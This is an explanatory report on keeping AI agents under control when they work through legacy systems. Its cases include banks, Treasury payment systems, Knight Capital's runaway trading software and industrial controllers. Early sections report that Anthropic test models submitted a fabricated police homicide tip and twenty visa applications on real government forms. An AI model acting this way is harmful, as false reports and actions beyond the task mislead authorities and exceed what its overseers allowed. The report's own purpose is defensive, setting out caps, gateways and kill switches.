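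When an agent uses a screen built for people, the system still receives the meaning of each action. If an agent pays a bill through a bank's website, the bank receives the payee and the amount in labelled fields, just as it would from a person. But the bank doesn't know who or what entered them, because the login identifies the customer whoever is typing. The bank can look for signs of software, such as very fast form-filling or a network address that belongs to a data centre, but these are weak evidence because password managers and budgeting apps can produce them too. Even if the bank correctly guesses that software is at work, it still doesn't know whether the customer agreed to the payment.

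Most banks allow agents read-only access, which they already give to budgeting apps such as Quicken, or are moving towards it. If the bank issues the agent its own credential for this, it can identify the agent, restrict it to viewing and cut it off without affecting the customer. But a customer who wants an agent to pay bills still has a reason to hand over the password. The bank then has to block the customer's login to stop the agent, which also locks the customer out. According to Mills, banks are planning for the "day after" such an incident, including how to secure accounts and restore customers' access quickly.

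### A false tip and twenty visa applications

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases that involved no login. The AI company's Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. One of the four categories of cases was submitting sensitive forms that the model should not have submitted. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". They don't show that the websites were legacy systems, but the form cases are relevant here because the forms were built for people.

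On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an automated test in which it had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a Philadelphia police tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, then submitted the form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a blog post that draws on Anthropic's report and press coverage. In Anthropic's view, the model had apparently been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

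Bot Mutiny cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while Anthropic says it was 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

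In a similar case, an Anthropic test model sent the State Department one non-immigrant visa application in May and 19 in August through a public web form, according to a department official cited by Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The official said that the department had processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised any department systems.

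### What the receiving systems could have recognised

The police website received very little evidence that an AI model had written the tip. The model left the name and contact fields empty, but a frightened witness might do the same, and requiring proof of identity would lose some genuine tips. The text was ordinary English. A detective might have noticed that the page contained no description for anyone to match, but an automatic filter probably wouldn't. The spam mark kept the tip from investigators, but the police could not tell from it that the writer was an AI model.

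The visa form asks for much more information, and nineteen applications in a month gave the department a better chance of spotting a pattern. A simple count could have flagged them if they came from the same network address or repeated the same details, though it couldn't catch a single false tip.

AI companies could have their agents sign web requests with a cryptographic key, so that a website can recognise the agent and look up who runs it. The website's owner would have to add software to check the signatures, but for an old site this could run on a gateway in front of it. Operators could choose not to use signatures, so an unsigned request could still come from a person or an agent.

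Anthropic was in a much better position than the police to catch the tip, because it knew which model was running, what its task was and which page it had opened. Browsers normally submit forms with a different type of web request from the one they use to fetch pages. A gateway around the test could therefore have let the model read pages freely and held every submission for a person to check. After the incidents, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has also built tools that, in its tests, blocked all the cases described.

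## The US Treasury payment systems in 2025

An agent working through a clerk's screen can do only what the screen allows, but a login to the database behind it may allow much more. In early 2025 the US Treasury hurriedly gave such a login to a newly hired software engineer. The officials in charge had to take the same steps as an organisation connecting an AI agent to an old system: set permissions, arrange monitoring and withdraw access at the end. Several of the officials described those steps under oath, and two audit offices later examined the records.

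### The systems and their age

The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, part of the Treasury, makes most of the federal government's payments. In fiscal year 2025, it made nearly 1.3 billion payments, worth over $6 trillion, for more than 250 federal bodies, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026).

Domestic payments go through the Payment Automation Manager (PAM). Robinson (2025), who oversees disbursements at the bureau, described the process in a sworn declaration. An agency sends PAM a file of payments, and PAM returns a report on any that look improper or fraudulent. The agency then certifies the payments in another program, the Secure Payment System (SPS), and PAM pays them. SPS requires one person to enter a set of payments and another to certify it.

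PAM's database was still on a mainframe in early 2025. The bureau has since moved it. Because the bureau could evidently change PAM, it may not have been a legacy system. The bureau's system for international payments, ITS.gov, dates from 2004 and has clearer gaps. It can't compare payments with the federal database of overdue debts, although the law requires the bureau to withhold money from many debtors. It also accepts batch numbers that an agency has already used. An official at another agency submitted six batches twice, and that agency took 38 days to recover nearly $300,000.

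### What the Treasury planned

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on 20 January 2025 and told each agency to set up a DOGE team. The Treasury's team had two members. Its leader, Thomas Krause, told a federal court that the team's work included modernising the payment systems and reducing improper payments, which agencies had estimated at $236 billion for 2023 (*Declaration of Thomas H. Krause*, 2025).

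On 26 January the bureau began a four-to-six-week plan for the team to follow payments from end to end. This meant reading source code and sensitive payment data in several systems. The team also helped the bureau pick out foreign aid payments for the State Department to review under another executive order. Staff sent the department copies of the payment files and left the originals in PAM.

Only one team member, the engineer Marko Elez, had his own login. Gioeli (2025), a deputy commissioner at the bureau, acknowledged in his declaration that Elez's access was broader than the bureau had given any one person before. The nearest precedent he offered was auditors' read-only access to systems that did not make payments. Bureau staff foresaw risks of payment disruption, exposure of sensitive data and misuse by an insider, and designed safeguards against all three. Krause accepted that the safeguards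 would make harm much less likely but could not rule it out.

### Safeguards inside and around the systems

Most of these safeguards were outside the payment systems themselves. The table draws on Gioeli's declaration and *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| Safeguard | Where it sat | What it caught, and when |
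|---|---|---|
| Bureau laptop, Elez's only means of connecting | Around | Blocked a USB device when he connected it |
| Copies of source code in a separate environment | Around | No known attempt to change the live code |
| Read-only permission on each database | Inside | No known attempt to change data, but the setting was wrong on SPS at first |
| Administrators watching his first sessions | Around | No unauthorised action |
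| Filter for sensitive data in outgoing email | Around | Missed a file of payment data on 30 January |
| Activity logs and a forensic review | Both | Found that email after he resigned on 6 February |

The laptop recorded Elez's activity and could block websites, cloud storage and USB devices. In February 2025 the judge in *State of New York v. Trump*, a lawsuit by 19 states, noted that the government had mentioned only an "ability" to block devices and had not confirmed that it did so. GAO later found that the laptop had blocked access to a USB device. Connecting the device did not in itself break the bureau's rules, and GAO could not determine what Elez had intended to use it for.

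Providing the source code as copies was probably the strongest safeguard. On 28 January the bureau gave Elez copies of the code for PAM, SPS and a system that pays out grants. He could edit the copies but had no way to publish his changes to the live systems or the test versions, whether or not anyone was watching him.

Administrators watched Elez's first PAM session closely on 3 February, but the judge found no sign that anyone monitored him after that day except through logs. The logs showed that he copied two files about the foreign aid agency USAID from PAM to his laptop. His read-only access allowed this because it prevented changes but not copying. Read-only access doesn't prevent overload either, so the bureau asked him to run his reviews at quiet times in case a complex query slowed payments down.

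Krause had no login. He watched staff use the systems, an arrangement officials called "over the shoulder" access. The logs recorded the staff member's account but not Krause's presence, and the bureau told GAO that it could not provide a full list of the systems he had seen.

### How the SPS account got permission to change data

The plan called for read-only access to every system. According to GAO, the error on SPS began with a service ticket, the form staff use to request access. The requester changed the access level for SPS several times between "read-only" and "read/write", and the last entry before approval was "read/write". The administrator misunderstood what the bureau wanted and gave Elez's account permission to create, change and delete data.

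GAO noted that the account could then have altered payment amounts. SPS requires one person to enter a payment and another to certify it, but this rule might not have helped, because a change made directly in the database may bypass the screens they use.

GAO found that the bureau had no process for comparing the access an administrator granted with the access an official had approved, and the bureau agreed to add one. But the account matched the ticket's last entry, so a clerk would have caught the error only by comparing the account with the plan.

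Official sources disagree about when Elez's account had permission to change data. In February 2025 Gioeli told the court that staff discovered the error on the morning of 6 February, and that Elez had the permission during a supervised session the day before but never used it. GAO and the Treasury Office of Inspector General both report that the account gained the permission on 31 January and lost it on 1 February, four days before Elez first logged in to SPS, so by their dates he could not have used it.

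The auditors' dates are probably right, because GAO took them from the account's logs, whereas Gioeli was describing a review that had barely begun. Neither audit office explains why his sworn statement was different. Gioeli also said that nobody had set up Elez's access to the bureau's central accounting system, but GAO lists read-only access from 3 February. All the official sources agree that nobody found any change to payment data, and bureau officials believe Elez did not know about the extra permission.

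### The email of 30 January

The other failure involved email rather than database permissions. GAO does not name the two team members, but the dates and job titles it gives match Krause and Elez. It reports that Krause asked a bureau employee for a spreadsheet of USAID payments and passed it to Elez, who emailed it to two DOGE team members at the General Services Administration. The file listed more than 350 people and the amounts they had received. Elez protected the file with a password but put the password in the same email. He also lacked the approval the bureau's rules required.

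The bureau's filter was set up mainly to catch personal data going to addresses outside the federal government. Staff also reviewed daily reports of such emails, but the reports left out messages to other agencies. So the bureau did not find the email until at least a week after Elez sent it, when it examined his laptop following his resignation. On 14 February, government lawyers still could not tell the judge whether his emails outside the Treasury contained sensitive payment data. The Treasury disclosed the details in March.

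The bureau rated the disclosure "low risk" because the file contained no social security numbers, addresses or dates of birth. Treasury lawyers told GAO that staff could not feasibly review every email containing unencrypted payment information that went to another agency. GAO replied that the bureau could set the filter to block such emails instead, and the bureau agreed to add controls.

### Disagreement over the safeguards

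The government argued that the safeguards had worked. Robinson said that, to the best of her knowledge, the bureau had made every payment an agency had certified. The foreign aid review had led to one cancellation, which the paying agency requested. Gioeli said preliminary log reviews showed no unauthorised use, but he said this before the Treasury disclosed the email.

The states argued that the Treasury had put their bank details and their residents' data at risk. On 21 February, Judge Jeannette Vargas largely agreed. She criticised a "rushed and ad hoc process" and barred the DOGE team from the payment systems. In March, the Plaintiff States (2025) complained that the government had filed 19 declarations, some correcting the same witnesses' earlier errors. Later evidence about training and vetting eased most of the judge's concerns. In May, her *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) allowed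 access for team members who met set conditions on training, vetting, supervision and safeguards. The government appealed, and the appeal was pending in late November 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*.

EPIC's *GAO report on DOGE payments access 'just the tip of the iceberg'* (2026) quotes the privacy group's deputy director, John Davisson, who said that the Treasury had "flouted basic security safeguards" and that the employee had broken the law. GAO made the narrower finding that the employee had broken the bureau's security rules.

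The two audit offices also reached different conclusions. GAO tested 14 controls on Elez's access and found that the bureau had fully implemented five. The Treasury Office of Inspector General looked at 20 users, found that staff had followed procedure for 19, and called the controls "generally adequate". It did not count the SPS error as a finding, because Elez never used the permission.

GAO's approach is more useful to anyone thinking of connecting an agent. According to the auditors' dates, the permission went unused because of lucky timing rather than a control, since Elez's first SPS session came four days after the correction.

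The age of the systems explains little of what went wrong. A confusing ticket, a badly configured email filter and an unwarranted assumption could cause the same trouble on a new system. Bureau staff assumed that Elez had signed the security rules because he had a bureau laptop, so they let him into the payment systems before he had signed. The bureau did withdraw his access on the day he resigned, whereas the General Services Administration had often failed to withdraw access from the custodians of its retired bots.

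### Verifying read-only access for an agent

Read-only access is set separately for each account in each database. Elez's account had the right setting on PAM but, for a time, the wrong one on SPS. An operator who plans to give an agent read-only access therefore has to check the setting in every database the agent can reach.

The check has two steps. An administrator first queries the database for the account's effective permissions, including any inherited from a group, then logs in as the agent and tries to change a dummy record, which the database should reject. The administrator should do both before the agent receives its credentials and again after anyone amends the request. If an old database can't restrict an account to reading, the operator can give the agent a copy of the data, as the bureau did with its source code. The copy will be slightly out of date, but the agent can't change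 a payment by altering it.

Logs can show a change only after somebody has made it, so they cannot replace a preventive control such as a correct permission. The Treasury's logs still let auditors establish that the SPS data had not changed. But correcting the permission within a day was quick enough only because nobody was using the account. An agent making one change a second could make 86,400 changes in a day, and recovering money after payment can take weeks, as it did with the duplicate batches on ITS.gov.

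### Where an agent differs from Elez

Elez apparently did not know he could change SPS data, and a person who doesn't know about a permission is unlikely to use it. An agent might discover the permission by accident, because it may try another method when one fails, and a command that changes data would work.

Some of the bureau's safeguards also depend on the user being a person. The Treasury checked Elez's fingerprints and background questionnaire, and if he had signed the security rules, it could have held him to them more easily. None of this works on an agent, so the responsibility falls on whoever deploys it.

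An agent is easier to restrain in other respects. It has no USB device to plug in, and an operator can choose not to give it an email tool. The harness can also record every tool call, whereas no one could record what Krause saw when he watched a colleague's screen. The closest equivalent for agents is one agent reading payment data and passing it to another, because the database's log then shows only the first agent.

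## Knight Capital and the kill switch in finance

The Treasury had a day to correct its mistake because nobody was using the account. The stockbroker Knight Capital had much less time on 1 August 2012, when one of its systems began sending huge numbers of unwanted orders to the US stock market. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The system was ordinary trading software without AI, so the case is evidence about stopping fast software, not about how AI models behave.

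The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

### Old code on the eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Some of it went through SMARS, a router that took a "parent" order from elsewhere in the firm and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues.

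SMARS contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code and did not retest Power Peg. If activated, Power Peg would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete, but this did no harm while the function was unused.

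In July 2012 Knight was preparing SMARS for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for retail investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code so that "yes" would start the new function instead. From 27 July it installed the new code on the eight SMARS servers in stages, and a technician missed one. Knight didn't require a second person to check, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still had Power Peg.

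Staff could have found out before trading began. From about 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

### Forty-five minutes

After the market opened at 9.30, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for completed parent orders, because another part of Knight's system had recorded the completions but did not report them to SMARS. SMARS turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades, an average of nearly 1,500 a second, involving more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

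Senior staff saw at the opening that something was wrong. Trades that matched no outstanding customer order were accumulating in a holding account, the 33 Account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The firm's main monitoring tool displayed positions after the trades had happened, and it lagged when volumes were high. It raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits. The 33 Account also held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the unmatched trades were coming from.

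Knight had no procedure for an incident like this. Its technology team looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading, and one attempted fix made matters worse. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which left the dangerous older version in place, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Removing the new code was a reasonable guess, because undoing the latest change is often the right first step when a system fails.

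When SMARS stopped, Knight was net long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. The loss came from closing those positions. Some press accounts still give it as $440 million, which was the company's estimate the day after the incident. Other investors were also affected. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume.

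### A limit where orders leave the firm

Knight had controls against erroneous orders, but most of them checked orders before they reached SMARS. The 212 parent orders were genuine, so those checks correctly let them through. The fault arose inside SMARS, and there were almost no controls on the orders SMARS sent to the market. SMARS applied one price limit, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 had.

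The SEC identified two controls that Knight lacked at this point. One would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that entered it. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and SMARS has already bought 1,000, such a control refuses the next child order. It needs a running total for each parent order, but its builder does not need to know that Power Peg exists.

The other was a cap on the whole firm's exposure that would automatically block new orders. The 33 Account's own $2 million limit would have been enough if Knight had connected it to SMARS. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed the limit almost at once. At a hundredth of that speed, it would have passed the limit in about 80 seconds. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

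A simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event, as the SEC also pointed out, but it would only catch installation mistakes. In October 2011, a different Knight desk kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight's fixes addressed that particular fault. A limit applied where orders leave the firm would work whatever the fault.

A gateway between an agent and an old system checks only what the agent asks for. At Knight, such a gateway would have received 212 valid requests. If the old system can turn one request into thousands, the owner needs a second checkpoint between that system and the outside world. The second checkpoint may well be easier to build, because payments and share orders have to leave in a format that the outside network accepts, with the amount and the recipient or stock in labelled fields, however obscure the code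 that produced them.

### The American and European rules

Knight was already under a legal duty to have such controls. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010. Brokers had to comply with most of it by 14 July 2011 and with the rest by 30 November 2011, eight months before the failure. The rule requires a broker with direct access to the market to have controls that are reasonably designed to:

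- block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a pre-set credit or capital limit;
- block erroneous orders, meaning those outside set limits on price or size, whether singly or over a short period, and those that look like duplicates.

The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

Knight's compliance department assessed the firm's controls before the July 2011 deadline and concluded that they were adequate. Its staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. They did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or notice that the monitoring tool could not block orders. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, but this statement did not meet the rule's certification requirement. Knight later paid $12 million to settle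 the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The European Union requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch, which Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 calls "kill functionality". Since January 2018, these firms have had to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue they are connected to. They must also be able to identify which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order; otherwise, they could only cancel all their orders at once.

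The same regulation requires automatic alerts to reach staff within five seconds of the event that causes them. Firms must also limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. When the algorithm reaches the limit, the system disables it until a designated employee turns it back on.

A firm can meet most of these requirements without changing its old trading code by putting the limits and the cancel command in the program that connects to the exchange. A kill switch there can cut off the old system's access, but it has to block new orders as well as cancel pending ones. If Knight had only cancelled pending orders, SMARS would have sent more within the second.

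Neither control reverses a completed trade. By the time anyone at Knight could have pressed a button, many trades had already gone through, and Knight would have had to sell those shares at whatever price it could get.

### Payments that are final in seconds

Unlike Knight, which had shares to sell, a company that pays the wrong person gets nothing it can resell, and instant payments leave very little time to cancel.

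The EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 requires instant payments in euros to reach the recipient's account within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, at any hour on any day. Banks in the euro area have had to offer customers such payments since October 2025. Under European payments law, a customer generally cannot revoke an order once the bank has received it, and Britain kept that rule after leaving the EU. British law gives banks until the end of the next business day to deliver a payment, but a transfer through the Faster Payments system usually arrives within seconds. In the United States, the Federal Reserve treats payments through FedNow, its instant payment service, as final once they settle.

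A command to cancel all pending payments therefore cancels almost nothing. If an agent sends 20 instant payments a second and each takes ten seconds at most, no more than 200 are in transit at any moment, and the customer usually has no right to recall even those. The bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but in most cases the recipient has to agree, and may already have spent it.

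### Sixty-five seconds of payments

To compare a kill switch with a cap, suppose a company's agent goes wrong and starts sending 20 payments of £500 every second. Staff take 60 seconds to notice, and the switch takes another 5 seconds to cut the agent's access to the payment system. In those 65 seconds, the agent sends 1,300 payments worth a total of £650,000.

Now suppose a gateway limits the agent to 100 payments a minute. Over 65 seconds that comes to about 108 payments, or £54,000.

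| Arrangement | Payments sent | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| No cap; 60 seconds to notice, 5 to stop | 1,300 | £650,000 |
| No cap; the switch works instantly | 1,200 | £600,000 |
| No cap; staff notice in 30 seconds | 700 | £350,000 |
| Cap of 100 a minute, evenly spaced | About 108 | About £54,000 |
| Cap of 100 a minute, in bursts | 200 | £100,000 |
| Gateway cuts off the agent after 100 payments in a minute | 100 | £50,000 |

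The cap saves almost £600,000, even if noticing the problem and switching the system off take just as long. Making the switch instant saves only £50,000, because nearly all of the delay is in noticing.

The number of payments that get through depends on how the gateway applies the cap. The figure of 108 assumes that it releases one payment every 0.6 seconds. If it instead allows 100 payments and then blocks the rest until the next minute, the agent sends 100 in 5 seconds and another 100 just before the switch takes effect, for a total of 200, nearly twice as many.

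A cap alone only slows the loss. If nobody notices, the capped agent still pays out £50,000 a minute and reaches £650,000 in 13 minutes, so the company needs the switch too. The last row of the table combines the cap and the switch. The gateway treats reaching the cap as a sign of a fault and automatically cuts off the agent's access, so the loss no longer depends on how quickly a person notices. The European regulation requires the same automatic cutoff for repeated trading strategies.

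The cap also has to cover the value of payments. An agent limited to 100 payments a minute could send 100 payments of £50,000 and lose £5 million in one minute without breaching that limit. The Instant Payments Regulation lets bank customers in the EU have their bank set a maximum amount for instant payments, per day or per transaction. A company can use that limit even if its own accounting system is too old to support one.

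Caps interfere with legitimate work. With a cap of 100 payments a minute, an agent would need 20 minutes to pay 2,000 salaries, and an automatic cut-off would stop it straight away. The company would have to raise the limit on payday or send the salaries by another route. A cap also doesn't stop an agent from making wrong payments at a normal pace.

Another option is to hold the agent's payments before releasing them. With a two-minute hold, staff who notice a fault within 60 seconds can delete every faulty payment before any money moves. The EU's ten-second limit starts when the bank receives the order, so a company can hold its own agent's payments before sending them to the bank. The bank, however, generally can't impose the same delay on a customer's instant payment. Where a payment isn't urgent, a hold is probably the best protection available, because it gives staff time to cancel.

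### Stopping partway through

Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, warns in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* that taking an AI system offline in the middle of payments or fraud screening, with no fallback, "is its own operational incident". He recommends first slowing the system, then restricting it, then requiring a person's approval, and only then stopping it completely.

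Suppose someone halts a run of 1,000 supplier payments after the 612th. Staff then need to know which 612 suppliers were paid. If the old payment system records only that the run failed, they may well run it again and pay those suppliers twice. The gateway can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference and refusing any reference it has already released, which is the kind of check Knight lacked. With this check in place, stopping between payments is fairly safe, and the remaining 388 payments are only late.

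Someone also needs the authority to act. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting a large broker during trading hours loses it business, so an engineer without advance permission may hesitate. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a bank has to decide in advance who may use the switch, what triggers it and what takes over. He added that a switch the bank has never tested in production "isn't a control".

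### What 230 bankers answered

It is unclear how many banks could stop an AI system, although one survey has produced alarming headlines. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April 2026. One question was "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?"

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Regulatory reporting for AI failures | 37.83% |
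| Model kill-switch protocols | 34.35% |
| Customer remediation or preparedness for adversarial attacks (two separate answers) | 27.82% together |

The 34.35% amounts to 79 people, who chose the kill switch as the weakest of four areas. A banker whose employer has a working switch could still have chosen it if the other three areas were in better shape, and one whose employer has no switch could have chosen regulatory reporting instead. The share of banks without a kill switch could therefore be higher or lower than 34%.

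The survey shows that many of the people responsible for AI risk at US banks regard stopping a model as a weak point, but it does not support two claims American Banker made about it. The headline, which adds the top two answers together, says that 72% of banks lack kill switches and failure reporting, and the article opens by stating that more than a third of bankers cannot confidently say they have kill switches. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services to banks, also overstated the result by heading its discussion "Institutions unprepared to stop or report a failure". The question was also about AI models in general, and a bank may be able to switch off a credit-scoring model without being able to halt an agent's payments.

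### What supervisors asked in 2026

Bank supervisors spent much of 2026 asking about this without setting firm rules. In April, the OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced their guidance on managing the risks of models but excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. But both agencies soon began asking about AI, including kill switches, in every routine examination. Tolomia (2026), *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, cites a Reuters report for this. Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that its three unnamed sources feared formal guidance would quickly go out of date, so supervisors were expected to rely on broad principles for the time being.

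By October, three US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

European supervisors put more weight on cyberattacks and recovery. *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) reported in July that the European Central Bank had given banks, including the European units of several large American banks, until 31 October to fix gaps in their defences against AI-related cyber threats. Anand and colleagues report that the European Central Bank and the Bank of England were also pressing banks for better recovery plans. These plans help after an agent has done damage, but they don't stop the agent. In a speech at Sintra, Portugal, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden raised the possible need for circuit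 breakers or kill switches that firms could use to halt AI-driven activity, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

The most detailed document is the OCC's (2026) framework for bank examiners, issued on 4 November. It calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order, but the term covers ordinary software. The OCC advises examiners to judge a system by the consequences of its failure and how much authority it has, not by its sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. SMARS would have ranked high by these criteria, although it contained no AI.

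For more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank "may document and test" how it would detect, contain and suspend a failing system, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank may also weigh reversibility, among other factors, when it classifies a use, which would count against agents that send instant payments. But the framework creates no enforceable requirements. Knight failed to build the controls that a binding rule required, so a bank that treats testing as optional could easily end up with an untested kill switch.

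## Industrial controllers in plants and utilities

Waterworks, refineries and power stations depend on operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Halting the wrong machine at a waterworks can make a tank overflow or cause a town to lose its water pressure, whereas halting an agent partway through a bank's payment run means some suppliers get their money late. Much OT has been in service for decades, and it supports fewer of the controls on agents than a bank's mainframe, which at least checks which account a request comes from.

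### A controller and its cycle

In many automated plants, the computer closest to the machinery is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged device that reads sensors and drives equipment in a fixed, repeating cycle. Suppose a PLC controls the pump that fills a tank at a waterworks. In each cycle, it reads the tank's level sensor, runs its program, switches the pump on or off, and handles messages from other computers. A cycle typically takes between a few milliseconds and a few tens of milliseconds. If a cycle takes too long, a watchdog timer halts the program so that a frozen PLC does not leave the pump running.

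The program compares the water level with a setpoint, a target value in the PLC's memory. If the setpoint is 300 centimetres, the pump runs whenever the level is below that. An operator usually changes the process by changing the setpoint, and an agent would do the same.

The agent is therefore outside the loop that runs the pump. If the agent crashes or responds slowly, the PLC still fills the tank correctly. But if the agent's last setpoint was wrong, the PLC keeps using it. At ten milliseconds a cycle, the PLC applies the wrong setpoint 6,000 times a minute, with no further tool call for anyone to block.

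### From the pump to the office

Engineers commonly describe a plant with the Purdue model, which sorts the plant's computers into levels by their distance from the physical process. The table follows the version in a December 2025 guide to using AI in OT, published by the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies.

| Level | What is there | At the waterworks |
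|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors and valves | The level sensor and the pump |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The control-room screen that displays the tank |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | A database of past readings |
| 4 and 5 | Office and company networks | Email, billing and purchasing |

Many plants also put a buffer network, or demilitarised zone, between levels 3 and 4, so that office computers never connect directly to the plant's. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant. To change the tank's setpoint, an agent at level 4 or 5 has to get a request down to level 1. The computers along the way are mostly ordinary ones that can run modern security software, but the PLC that receives the request often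 can't.

### Twelve bytes with no sender

Many PLCs accept commands in Modbus, a simple format for messages between industrial devices. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006) calls it the industry's de facto standard for serial connections since 1979. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Messaging on TCP/IP Implementation Guide V1.0b* (2006) defines a short header for sending Modbus messages over ordinary computer networks as well. A request to change the tank's setpoint to 300 contains seven fields.

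| Field | Bytes | Value here | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction identifier | 2 | 41 | Matches the reply to the request |
| Protocol identifier | 2 | 0 | Marks the message as Modbus |
| Length | 2 | 6 | Counts the bytes that follow |
| Unit identifier | 1 | 1 | Picks out one device behind a gateway |
| Function code | 1 | 6 | Means "write a single register" |
| Register address | 2 | 1 | Says where in memory to write |
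| Register value | 2 | 300 | The new setpoint |

None of the fields identifies the sender. If the control-room computer sends this request once for an operator and once for an agent, the PLC receives the same twelve bytes both times, apart from the transaction number. The network packet around the message contains the sending computer's address, and Modbus-IDA describes an optional check of that address against a list. The check distinguishes between computers, but not between users or programs on the same computer. If the agent and the operators all go through one gateway, the PLC receives only the gateway's address.

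Before acting on the request, the PLC checks that it supports the function, that the register exists and that the value is valid. For a single register, though, any whole number from 0 to 65,535 is valid, so a setpoint of 3,000 centimetres for a four-metre tank passes.

A checkpoint in front of the PLC has the same difficulty as one that receives "press F5 at row 12". Modbus-IDA lets each manufacturer decide what the registers stand for, so somebody has to map them before the checkpoint can distinguish a water level from a pump speed. Register numbers are also easy to get wrong, because the specification numbers registers from 1 but addresses them from 0, so register 2 is sent as address 1. An agent that copies a register number from a manual into the address field writes to the next register instead, and the PLC may well accept the write.

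When a write succeeds, the PLC's reply only repeats the request. The agent learns that the PLC has stored the value, but not whether the pump has started or even has power. The agent has to read a sensor to find that out.

One useful control is a line in the PLC's own program that makes it ignore any setpoint outside, say, 50 to 350 centimetres. The limit applies no matter who sends the request, much as a cap on orders leaving Knight's router would have worked no matter what the fault was. But the owner may have to wait months for a maintenance shutdown before changing the program.

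### Identities, logs and timed access on old devices

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (29 April 2026), written with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State, explains why these gaps are hard to close. Zero trust, the approach behind most of the recommended controls on agents, means checking identity and context on each request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. The guide says that applying the office version of zero trust to OT wholesale is "neither reasonable nor feasible". It covers staff, suppliers and intruders rather than AI agents, but the limits it describes come from the devices, so they apply equally to agents.

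Many OT systems predate modern identity management, and operators may share one privileged account. For existing systems, CISA accepts a combination of physical controls, careful handling of who knows what, and procedures for departing employees. A shared password is less of a risk when people have to get through a locked control-room door to use it. A plant loses that safeguard if it gives the shared account to an agent with a network connection, because the agent can log in without going through the door.

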